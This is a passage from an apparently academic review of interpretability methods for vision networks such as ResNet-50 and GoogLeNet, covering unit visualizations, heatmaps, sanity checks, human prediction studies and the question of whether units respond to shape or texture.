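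Geirhos and colleagues also define texture differently from Burgert and colleagues. They count a picture packed with bottles as a texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would describe the bottle necks in it as local shape. This view is close to that of Baker and colleagues, who argued seven years earlier that networks use local contour features, although the titles of the two papers seem to contradict each other.

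"Architectural" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a ResNet-50 must classify cue-conflict images by texture, which the training experiments refute. It could also mean that convolutional networks can't learn to use the arrangement of parts, however they are trained. None of these experiments settles that second claim, because a network could get a high shape bias from contours alone.

Other disagreements are factual and would remain even if everyone agreed on terms. One is how much of ResNet-50's collapse under fine shuffling comes from broken contours, how much from lost arrangement and how much from the borders. Another is how far the texture bias would shrink if texture covered only the object. The largest open question is whether the networks with 62% or 81% shape bias depend on global shape. Answering it requires images that keep the parts intact and change only their positions.

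## Inspecting single units with images and heatmaps

To explain a network's answers in behavioural tests, researchers usually start with single units, because they can make a picture for each one. The picture may be a photograph that activates the unit, the parts of a photograph that contribute to its activation, or an image that an algorithm builds from noise. Heatmaps show which parts of an image contribute to the network's final answer. It is easy to read too much into all of these pictures, especially when they contain a recognisable outline.

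### Photographs that activate a unit

The simplest method needs only a trained network and a large set of photographs:

1. Run every photograph through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Rank the photographs by their highest activation and keep the top few.
3. Crop each one to the unit's receptive field at the position of that highest activation.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, printed the nine image patches that most strongly activated each unit they showed. In the last layers of ResNet-50, cropping an image to the unit's receptive field removes nothing, because the field covers the whole image. But *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that a pixel's influence falls off roughly as a bell curve from the centre, so only a fraction of the receptive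 field has much influence. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) estimates this smaller region from the unit's top images. A tighter crop is easier to read, though it can hide a weak influence from the rest of the object.

The top images are also an extreme sample. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) recorded AlexNet's activations on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. For one unit, 59 of the top 60 photographs showed Monarch butterflies, which makes it look like a Monarch detector. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs in the set, and the unit's activation was exactly zero for another 72. At the activation threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images, about 99% of the images above the threshold were not Monarchs.

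That last figure is weaker evidence against a Monarch detector than it looks, because Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs. A unit that responded to every Monarch and to one in ten other images would still produce about 72,000 false alarms for 1,241 hits. The Monarchs that produced zero activation are harder to reconcile with a Monarch detector. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other categories. It could be the outline of the wings or their orange-and-black pattern, and the top 60 photographs contain both.

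### Projecting an activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus tried to strip away the parts of each patch that don't contribute to the activation. They ran the network in reverse, using what they call a deconvolutional network:

1. Run the photograph forwards and note, at each max pooling step, which position in each neighbourhood had the largest activation.
2. In the unit's layer, keep the activation of interest and set all others to zero.
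3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back at the position noted in step 1.
4. Set negative values to zero.
5. Apply the layer's weights in reverse, which spreads each value over the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 down to the pixels.

The result looks like a piece of the photograph with the contributing structures standing out. For one unit in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections all showed the grass in the background. Other projections showed corners in the second layer, mesh patterns in the third, dog faces in the fourth, and whole dogs or keyboards in the fifth. These pictures encouraged the early belief in a hierarchy of shapes.

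However, the method takes the position of every structure from the photograph. If a unit responds to fur and a dog fills most of its receptive field, the projection may show a dog-shaped area of fur, even if the unit would respond just as strongly to a rug. The method also suits ResNet-50 poorly. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method doesn't always work well without max pooling, and gave no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of the network in that paper. ResNet-50 has only one max pooling layer, near the input.

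### Synthesizing an image for a unit

Activation maximization needs no photograph. It searches for the image $x$ that maximizes

$$a_k(x)-\lambda R(x),$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of unit $k$, $R$ is a penalty on unnatural images, called a regularizer, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The algorithm starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect this quantity, and moves all the pixels a little in the direction that increases it:

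$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big(a_k(x)-\lambda R(x)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman credit Erhan and colleagues with the idea.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that the method separates the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them. For instance, most photographs of car wheels include a road, but the search favours a road only if the road raises the activation.

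In practice the plain search doesn't work, because it produces images full of noise and fine repetitive patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. Olah and colleagues attribute these patterns partly to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions. They describe several remedies, which affect the image in different ways.

| Choice | What the algorithm does | Effect on the picture |
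|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalty | Penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step | Less noise, but also weaker edges |
| Transformation robustness | Shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step | Suppresses patterns that depend on exact pixel positions |
| Learned prior | Uses a second model to keep the image close to real photographs | Most realistic, but the second model may have supplied some of the content |
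| Decorrelated steps | Adjusts spatial frequencies and uncorrelated colours instead of pixels | Fewer fine patterns, and a clearer picture sooner |

Olah and colleagues made most of their own pictures by combining decorrelated steps with transformation robustness. They ran 2,560 steps, and before each one they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

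These choices matter for questions about shape. A frequency penalty weakens edges and fine texture, so their absence from the picture is weak evidence that the unit ignores them. A learned prior may add features that the unit doesn't respond to. If fur nearly always appears with a dog in the photographs used to train the prior, the algorithm may draw a whole dog for a unit that responds only to fur.

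Even a good picture shows only one of the images that activate a unit. An image generated for one unit in GoogLeNet had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The unit responded mostly to fur texture, and the photographs that activated it most included a spoon of similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, so no single description fits it.

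Gale and colleagues used a learned prior to generate 100 images for each of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, then asked volunteers whether each unit's images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3% of the units, compared with 59% of the output units. But the researchers had told them to answer no if the images shared only a shape, texture or colour. A clear curve detector would therefore have counted as a failure, so the 4.3% is a poor guide to how many units respond to shape. Fel, Boissin and colleagues have since proposed a version of feature visualization for deeper networks in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Separate experiments are needed to test whether such images help people predict a unit's response to photographs.

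### One position or the whole channel

A convolutional unit has an activation at every position, so the researcher must also decide which activations to maximize. Olah and colleagues mostly maximized the activation over all positions at once, which fills the image with copies of whatever drives the unit. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) warn that this often hides a response to shape. One unit in VGG-19 responded to a circular pattern in one corner of its receptive field, with rays pointing towards the opposite corner. When they maximized its response across a larger image, they got an image full of slanting edges with no circle.

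They therefore worked with a single position and searched for six images at once. The algorithm rewarded high activations, resemblance to natural images and a large distance between the two most similar images in the set. They made the images as different as possible while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

Some of VGG-19's units responded to texture, including one that responded to a dark grid regardless of the position or orientation of its lines. Others responded to a form in a particular place, such as a circular contour in the lower half of the receptive field, in many colours and sizes. To measure the difference, Cadena and colleagues synthesized an image twice as wide as the receptive field and adjusted it to maximize the unit's average activation across crops from every position. They divided that average by the unit's average activation on its six images. A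 texture unit scores close to 1 because every crop of its texture activates it strongly, while a unit that responds to a contour only in a particular place scores much lower.

The early layers of ResNet-50 had far fewer texture units than those of VGG-19. This is compatible with ResNet-50 usually classifying cue-conflict images by texture. The receptive fields in these layers are small, so "shape" here means a short curve or corner in a particular place, and later layers can combine many such pieces into a detector for a texture such as fur.

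### Labelling units automatically

So far a person has had to look at each set of pictures and name what they have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step with Broden, a dataset in which most labels mark the exact pixels they apply to. For each unit $k$, their method works as follows:

1. Record the unit's activations at all positions in all images, and choose the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed.
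2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region $M_k$ where it reaches the threshold.
3. For each concept $c$, compare this region with the labelled region $L_c$ by dividing their overlap by their combined area, summed over the images:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum|M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum|M_k\cup L_c|}$$

4. Give the unit the label with the highest score, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

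If the marked and labelled regions have the same total area, an overlap of only about 8% is enough to meet the cut-off. The cut-off is stricter for concepts that cover more of the images. For example, if dogs cover 5% of all pixels and the unit marks 0.5%, the score is only 0.10 even when everything the unit marks lies on a dog. To reach 0.04, about 42% of the marked area must lie on dogs.

Broden has labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours, but none for shapes such as "round" or "elongated". A unit that responds to fur and a unit that responds to the outline of a dog can both overlap the dog's pixels well enough to get the label "dog". A unit that responds to curves on all kinds of objects may get no label. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if its concept is missing from the dataset.

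Some of their examples show the same ambiguity. Human annotators called one AlexNet unit a window detector, while the method labelled it "chequered", which is a texture. A GoogLeNet unit responded to white ellipsoids and to jets, which share a colour and an elongated form. For AlexNet units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the descriptions written by people for the same layers.

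A labeled unit isn't necessarily a reliable detector of the whole category either. Gale and colleagues examined the three units with the highest "bus" scores in two GoogLeNets and a VGG-16. On average, photographs of buses activated these units more than other photographs did, but the two sets of activations overlapped a great deal.

### Heatmaps for a decision

An attribution heatmap marks the parts of an image that contributed to a particular answer. A widely used method is Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It calculates how much the score $s_c$ of category $c$ would change with each activation in the last convolutional layer. Averaging these gradients over all $Z$ positions gives one weight per unit:

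$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a_k(x,y)}$$

The heatmap is then the weighted sum of the activation maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k\,a_k(x,y)\Big)$$

In ResNet-50, the map has 7 × 7 cells, and on a 224-pixel image each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide. The classifier takes a weighted sum of averaged activations, so the weights $\alpha_k$ are proportional to the classifier's own weights. Before the negative values are removed, each cell shows how much its position adds to the score.

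A heatmap doesn't show whether the evidence at a position is texture or shape. Suppose the giraffe classifier with a score of 3P + 2N is given two photographs. In the first, the cell over the neck has P = 4 and N = 0, because the network has detected brown patches but no long neck. In the second, the same cell has P = 0 and N = 6, because the coat is plain but the neck is obvious. The cell contributes 12 to the score in both cases, so the heatmap is equally bright there.

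Selvaraju and colleagues mention a similar limitation. Their heatmap for "tiger cat" shows where the cat is, but it is too coarse to show why the network chose that kind of cat. They multiplied it by a finer map from guided backpropagation, which follows gradients back to the pixels and discards the negative ones on the way. The combined map, Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the cat's stripes, ears and eyes. However, the finer map is unreliable, even though it seems to add the detail needed to tell surface from contour.

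### Sanity checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, with random ones, working from the output layer down to the input. A heatmap that explains the trained network should change a great deal when its weights are replaced this way. In another test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorized over 95% of the labels, then compared the resulting heatmaps with those of properly trained networks.

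Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when the weights were random. For some other methods, including integrated gradients, a bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized, even though the signs of the values no longer matched the original map.

The surviving pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that marks sharp changes in brightness. Adebayo and colleagues explain why using a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby activations are above zero. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but both change at an edge. Edges therefore appear in the map even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues also mention theoretical work suggesting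 that guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional method of Zeiler and Fergus partly reconstruct the input.

This problem is especially serious for research on shape. Someone who sees the outline of a cat in a heatmap may conclude that the network used the outline, even though the method would have drawn it for an untrained network too. Researchers still apply the check to new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). But passing it shows only that the map depends on the trained weights. Grad-CAM, for example, passes but can't separate shape from texture within a cell.

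Heatmaps can also be made without gradients, by covering parts of the image. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability the network gave to the correct label. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, that probability fell sharply, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball" because the dog had a ball. This is direct evidence that the face mattered to the decision. But the square hides the fur and the contours together, so the test can't show whether the network relied on texture or shape.

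### Working out what a wheel unit responds to

Suppose the top images for a unit in ResNet-50 all show wheels. This example is realistic, because *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) found that 34 of 105 labelled object parts, including wheels, emerged in a network's units. The images alone leave at least four explanations open. The unit may respond to the round outline, the spokes, the texture of rubber, or the road and car around the wheel. For any of the first three, network dissection might well return "wheel", and a heatmap would highlight the wheel.

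To separate them, a researcher has to alter the images so that the explanations predict different activations.

| Altered image | Outline | Spokes | Rubber | Road and car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel alone on a plain background | high | high | high | low |
| Road and car with the wheel painted out | low | low | low | high |
| Smooth disc without spokes | high | low | low | low |
| Spokes without a rim | low | high | low | low |
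| Close-up of tyre tread | low | low | high | low |

The table assumes that only one feature matters, which may be false. Suppose the rim adds 6 to the unit's weighted sum, the spokes add 5 and the constant $b_k$ is −7. The rim alone gives −1 and the spokes alone give −2, and the ReLU turns both into zero. Together they give 4. Someone who tested each feature separately would conclude that neither matters, but the unit responds to the combination. It is safer to test all 16 combinations of the four features, on several different wheels.

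The alterations can also mislead. Replacing a wheel with a plain disc removes its inner contours as well as its texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) raises this problem with silhouettes and recommends style transfer instead. With style transfer and no background texture, ImageNet-trained networks had a shape bias of 66%, whereas the earlier silhouette tests had found a texture bias. Style transfer could replace the wheel's rubber texture while keeping the rim and spokes, but it couldn't separate the rim from the spokes.

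A single number can then summarise how much the unit responds to each kind of change. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) uses one for models of neurons in V4, an area of the monkey's visual cortex. If $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the responses across a set of shapes and $\sigma_T$ the standard deviation across a set of textures, the index is

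$$\frac{\sigma_S-\sigma_T}{\sigma_S+\sigma_T}.$$

If the wheel unit's activations have a standard deviation of 3 across different outlines and 1 across different surfaces, the index is 0.5, which indicates greater sensitivity to shape. The index also depends on the choice of images. Using very different outlines, such as circles and triangles, but similar surfaces, such as two kinds of rubber, would raise the index for almost any unit.

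Even if the unit clearly responds to round outlines, that is evidence only about local shape, because a wheel is just one part of a car. It also does not show that the network recognises cars by their wheels. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs of a car, the most active unit in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the side, but covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct label more than covering the lettering did. To find out whether the wheel's shape affects the decision, the researcher has to record the network's score for "car" on the same altered images.

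## Checking whether unit images explain natural image processing

An image that strongly activates a unit explains the unit's behavior only if people can use it to predict how the unit responds to other images. Looking at the image can't show whether they can, so researchers have measured how well people predict activations using such images and tested whether synthetic images and photographs have similar effects inside the network.

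### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs, one that strongly activated a particular unit of GoogLeNet and one that activated it very weakly. Beside these were nine reference images that strongly activated the same unit and nine that activated it least. Participants picked the photograph that seemed to match the strongly activating references, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the correct answer. Someone guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

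The reference images were either other ImageNet photographs, which the researchers intended as a simple baseline, or synthetic images made with the activation-maximization method of Olah and colleagues. In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and little more often than chance with no reference images. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

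The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 units. With the same number of references, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. With one strongly activating reference, it was about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Laypeople did about as well as experts. The samples are small, but the advantage of photographs appeared in both experiments and in most layers.

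Photographs may have had an unfair advantage as explanations, because the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that an explanation is meant to show how a unit behaves on natural images. That seems right for explaining how ResNet-50 classifies photographs of cats, but synthetic images might still help more with unusual inputs.

The first experiment also bears on Kriegeskorte's worry that published pictures show unusually interpretable units. Nine of the 45 units were hand-picked for being easy to interpret, and participants did only slightly better on them than on the 36 random ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only nine hand-picked units and ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

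For research on shape, a more serious limitation is that the two photographs were very different. To measure the best performance people could achieve, Borowski and colleagues took one from roughly the 110 most activating of 50,000 photographs and the other from the 20 least activating. Such photographs usually differ in many ways at once. For the AlexNet unit whose top images nearly all showed Monarch butterflies, someone who thinks it responds to the outline of the wings and someone who thinks it responds to the orange-and-black pattern would both correctly pick a butterfly over a car park. A score of 92% shows that people can tell which photographs activate a unit, but they can do this without knowing whether shape or texture is responsible.

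Olah and colleagues argued that synthetic images isolate the causes of an activation. If so, these images should help people understand those causes better than photographs do. Zimmermann, Borowski and others tested people's causal understanding of activations in 2021. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports that the synthetic images helped, but no more than strongly activating photographs did.

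### Larger and newer networks

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and later networks might be easier to understand, because a network with more units can rely less on single units that respond to several unrelated things. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore ran the two-photograph task on nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. The nine included the standard ResNet-50 and another ResNet-50 trained on 400 million captioned images. For each network they drew 84 units at random, and 30 online workers judged each unit. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

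With photographs as references, people scored around 80%, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. People scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for every network tested with both. A ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial changes (tiny alterations designed to cause errors) produced more helpful synthetic images than the standard ResNet-50, but photographs were still far better.

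The usual settings for synthetic images might have caused this result, because researchers had tuned them for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues found that these settings don't transfer well, and that the best values can differ even between two units in the same layer. They adjusted the number of steps and the variety of the images separately for each unit, and made sure that the synthetic images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph. This addresses the most obvious source of unfairness, though they left the rest of the method unchanged.

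They then made the task harder for the two ResNet-50s by taking the query photographs from slightly less extreme activations. At the first level of difficulty, the strongly activating photograph still activated the unit more than about 99% of photographs did. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic references. It also fell sharply with photographic references, and people did not always find the same units easy as before.

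In a collection of 1.2 million photographs, about 12,000 lie above the 99th percentile of a unit's activation. The reference images came from the very top of that range and evidently gave people a poor idea of what the rest had in common. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the most extreme activations formed a separate cluster, which might have meant that the unit was responding to something else in those images, but the distribution tapered off smoothly.

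Part of the difficulty may come from studying single units. If ResNet-50 represents a feature through a combination of many units, no set of reference images for one of them will make its behaviour easy to predict. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their task assumes one feature per unit, but point out that people still did better than chance.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

People might do badly with synthetic images because the images are hard to read, even if the network processes them much like photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore compared the network's activations directly in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used GoogLeNet's output units because each has a known category. If a synthetic image for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do.

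Their sanity check works as follows:

1. Synthesize images for the output unit of a category. Geirhos and colleagues made ten for each of ten random categories.
2. Run these images and ordinary photographs through the network, leaving out photographs that it misclassifies, and record all the activations in each layer.
3. For two images, replace each activation in a layer by its rank within that layer, and calculate the correlation between the two lists of ranks. This is Spearman's correlation, $\rho$. It is 1 if the activations have the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.
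4. Average $\rho$ over pairs of photographs from the same category, pairs of photographs from different categories, and pairs made up of a photograph and a synthetic image for its category.
5. Place the third average on a scale set by the other two:

$$s=\frac{\rho_{\text{synthetic}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}.$$

Suppose that in some layer the average correlation is 0.30 between two cat photographs, 0.20 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.21 between a cat photograph and a synthetic cat. Then $s$ is (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1, so the synthetic cat resembles a cat photograph only slightly more than an aeroplane photograph does.

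In the real network, $s$ stayed close to zero through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful visualization could differ from photographs in low-level features such as colour, but the poor match extended into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

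The scores could be low simply because synthetic images look so unlike anything in ImageNet. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues used photographs from two other collections, one of which, NINCO, contains no ImageNet categories. Same-category photographs from these collections still resembled each other much more than synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. However, this control compares unfamiliar photographs with one another, while the main test compares an unfamiliar kind of image with a familiar one, which is a harder match. Comparing sketches of cats with photographs of cats would have been a closer control.

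The correlation also depends on where features appear. GoogLeNet's first convolutional layer has 802,816 activations, one for each of its 64 units at each of 112 × 112 positions, and the check ranks each one separately. A synthetic image with ears and eyes scattered across it could activate the same units as a photograph of a cat but in different places, and would get a low score. Averaging each unit's activations over positions before calculating the correlation would help show how much of the mismatch comes from different features and how much from a different arrangement, which would be useful for research on global shape.

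The result therefore shows that the network processes these synthetic images differently from photographs, but a test of ten output units in one network can't support the general conclusion. The test didn't directly examine images made for intermediate units, such as a curve detector. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the difference in processing may explain why photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. That is plausible, but those experiments used intermediate units.

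A high score would not guarantee a correct explanation either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow in a field could pass the check, even though the unit does not respond to the cow.

### What a maximum leaves undetermined

Even if a method always found the image that activates a unit most, that image wouldn't determine the unit's activation for other images. Similarly, the location and height of a country's highest mountain tell us almost nothing about the elevation of any particular town.

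Take two imaginary units, A and B. Let $o$ be a number between 0 and 1 for how well the outline in an image matches a cat's, and $t$ a number between 0 and 1 for how well the surface matches cat fur. The units compute

$$A=0.95\,o+0.05\,t,\qquad B=0.05\,o+0.95\,t.$$

Both reach their maximum of 1 only when $o$ and $t$ are both 1, so the same image of a furry cat maximizes both. They also have the same minimum. On other ordinary photographs, their activations are very different:

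| Photograph | Outline, $o$ | Fur, $t$ | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furry cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hairless cat | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Fur rug | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Brick wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit A follows outline and unit B follows texture, but nobody could tell this from the furry cat alone. A varied set of images, like those of Cadena and colleagues, might help. With their 90% threshold for the average activation, the search could return hairless cats for unit A and rugs for unit B. But if unit A had a weight of 0.8 on outline and 0.2 on texture, a hairless cat would activate it to only 0.8, and the search would mostly return cats with at least some fur.

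Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that turns an image, represented by $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, into an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect visualization consists of the most and least activating images and their activations:

$$\Phi(f)=(x_{\min},\,x_{\max},\,f_{\min},\,f_{\max}).$$

A decoder $D$ is any rule, including a person's judgement, that uses this information to predict the unit's activation for every possible image. One very simple decoder always predicts the halfway value, $(f_{\min}+f_{\max})/2$. It can never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder $D$ and every function $f$, there is a function $f'$ with exactly the same visualization, $\Phi(f')=\Phi(f)$, for which

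$$\sup_x\big|f'(x)-D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big|\;\ge\;\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The left-hand side is the decoder's largest error on any image.

The proof needs only two functions of a single number $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$f_1(x)=\max(0,\,2x-1),\qquad f_2(x)=\min(1,\,2x).$$

Both are 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, so a visualization that reports these two points is the same for both. But $f_1$ stays at 0 until the midpoint and then rises, while $f_2$ rises to 1 by the midpoint and then stays there. At $x=0.5$, one is 0 and the other is 1. The decoder has to give the same prediction for both. If it predicts 0.5, it is off by 0.5 each time, and any other prediction is further from one of them. (Each function has a flat stretch, so the reported minimum or maximum is one of several. Giving the flat parts a very slight slope would remove the ties and hardly change the error.)

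The same example shows Geirhos and colleagues' second theorem, that a decoder can't reliably tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Both results hold for neural networks in general and for functions that never decrease as their inputs increase. Stronger assumptions help only a little. For convex functions, which curve upwards or are straight, the unavoidable error is still at least a quarter of the range. If $f$ is a straight line in one variable, its two end points determine it, but no unit in ResNet-50 is that simple.

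### What the theorem leaves open for trained networks

The theorem proves that a misleading function exists, but it doesn't show how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of ordinary training on ImageNet producing such units is an open problem. The functions in the proof are very simple, so there is no obvious reason why a network couldn't learn similar ones. But the theorem doesn't imply that ResNet-50 has any units like A and B.

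The proof also covers networks that fit their training data as well as possible, but it uses data constructed to suit the functions. Someone studying ResNet-50 knows that it learned from photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects, and may know what neighbouring units do. This knowledge could rule out many of the alternatives that the theorem allows. The theorem's error measure is also strict, because it is based on the worst prediction across all possible arrangements of pixels, most of which look like noise. A decoder could fail badly on some of these and still do well on nearly all photographs.

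That is why the theorem doesn't contradict the 82% accuracy with synthetic images. People's guesses can be right for the units that training produces, even if they would be wrong for other units with the same visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues add that an observer can't tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at, which is true if they have only the visualization. But a researcher who has the network can find out by running it on images of a hairless cat and a fur rug.

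The theory suggests that units with simpler behaviour should be easier to understand from their images, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet. They started from strongly activating photographs, raised the activation step by step, and measured how much the direction of change turned between steps. Units with smaller turns at the start were somewhat easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, showed no relationship with interpretability (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, which seems fair because the two measures gave different results.

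### Visualizations as hypotheses

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and proposed it as a building block to combine with other tools. On this view, a synthetic image is useful if it suggests a hypothesis worth testing. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree. They recommend using the images for exploration rather than confirmation, and always alongside other methods, such as looking at strongly activating photographs. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter its visualizations without noticeably changing its ordinary behaviour, so they advise outside auditors not to rely on the visualizations.

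*Probing the Probes* (2025) compares synthetic images with typical photographs for concepts such as "boat" and "cat", and finds them consistent. This agreement makes it less likely that the synthetic images show only artefacts of the search. But it doesn't show whether a unit responds to outline or fur, because the photographs and synthetic images for units A and B would all show furry cats.

Other researchers have tried to make the images more like natural ones. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts with a photograph and exaggerates whatever the unit responds to in it. The paper applies the sanity check and reports that, unlike conventional visualizations, the resulting images activate units through the same pathways as natural images. This is an improvement, although starting with a photograph gives the method an obvious advantage in that comparison. The photograph also supplies an outline,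 which may remain in the image even if the unit does not respond to it.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) departs further from activation maximization. The method collects photographs from a category, or patches that strongly activate a unit, and records the distribution of each channel's activations in several layers. It then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations have similar distributions. For intermediate units, it also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit, so that grass in the background of bird photographs doesn't end up in the picture of a beak.

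VITAL's images are much easier to recognize. Görgün and colleagues showed images generated for ResNet-50's categories to CLIP, a separate network that matches pictures with text. CLIP identified the right category for 67% of VITAL's images, compared with 69% of real photographs and 13% of images from the method of Fel and colleagues. Participants in a 58-person study also rated VITAL's images higher and described them more accurately.

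But recognizable images aren't necessarily better evidence about shape. VITAL uses a technique from style transfer that sorts activations by size before comparing them, which discards their positions. Like the texture measure of Gatys and colleagues, it therefore captures which features are present, but it directly captures their arrangement only within each unit's receptive field. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods they examined, including their own, have difficulty with complex spatial arrangements. If a VITAL image of a dog has its legs in the wrong place, the method may have lost the arrangement even though ResNet-50 uses it. If the legs are in the right place, the arrangement may have come from the reference photographs through units with large receptive fields, and the category's output unit may not depend on it.

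## Tracing how curve and object-part detectors are built

A picture of what activates a unit only suggests a hypothesis, and researchers have tested few such hypotheses thoroughly. The best-tested one concerns ten units in InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) for which the images synthesized to activate them all show a curve. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, expected to understand these units within a week but spent months on them. The units are in layer 3b, the fifth from the pixels if each Inception module counts as one layer.

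Their claim has four parts: (1) the curve itself causes the units to activate, rather than something that often accompanies curves; (2) curves of many radii, colours and textures activate them; (3) nothing else activates them to an important degree; and (4) the ten units together cover all orientations. The second part matters most for the dispute about shape and texture, because a unit that responded only to furry curves would be as much a texture detector as a shape detector.

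### Checking the detectors on photographs

Most of the manual work was on one unit, 3b:379. Its weighted sum before the ReLU averages about −200 across ImageNet images, and its activation is above zero in only 11% of cases. Many of its top photographs show clocks, so Cammarata and colleagues looked at the whole range of activations to check whether it was a clock detector. Weakly positive activations mostly came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Sums near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative sums came from curves rotated more than 45° away from the unit's preferred orientation.

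Cammarata then sampled equal numbers of images from each range of activation, over 800 in total, and labelled them by hand without seeing the activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images without a curve. Strong activations nearly always meant a curve. But strong activations are very rare, and after weighting by how often each activation level occurs, most of the images labelled as curves produced a weak activation or none. This resembles the AlexNet unit that gave zero for some Monarch butterflies.

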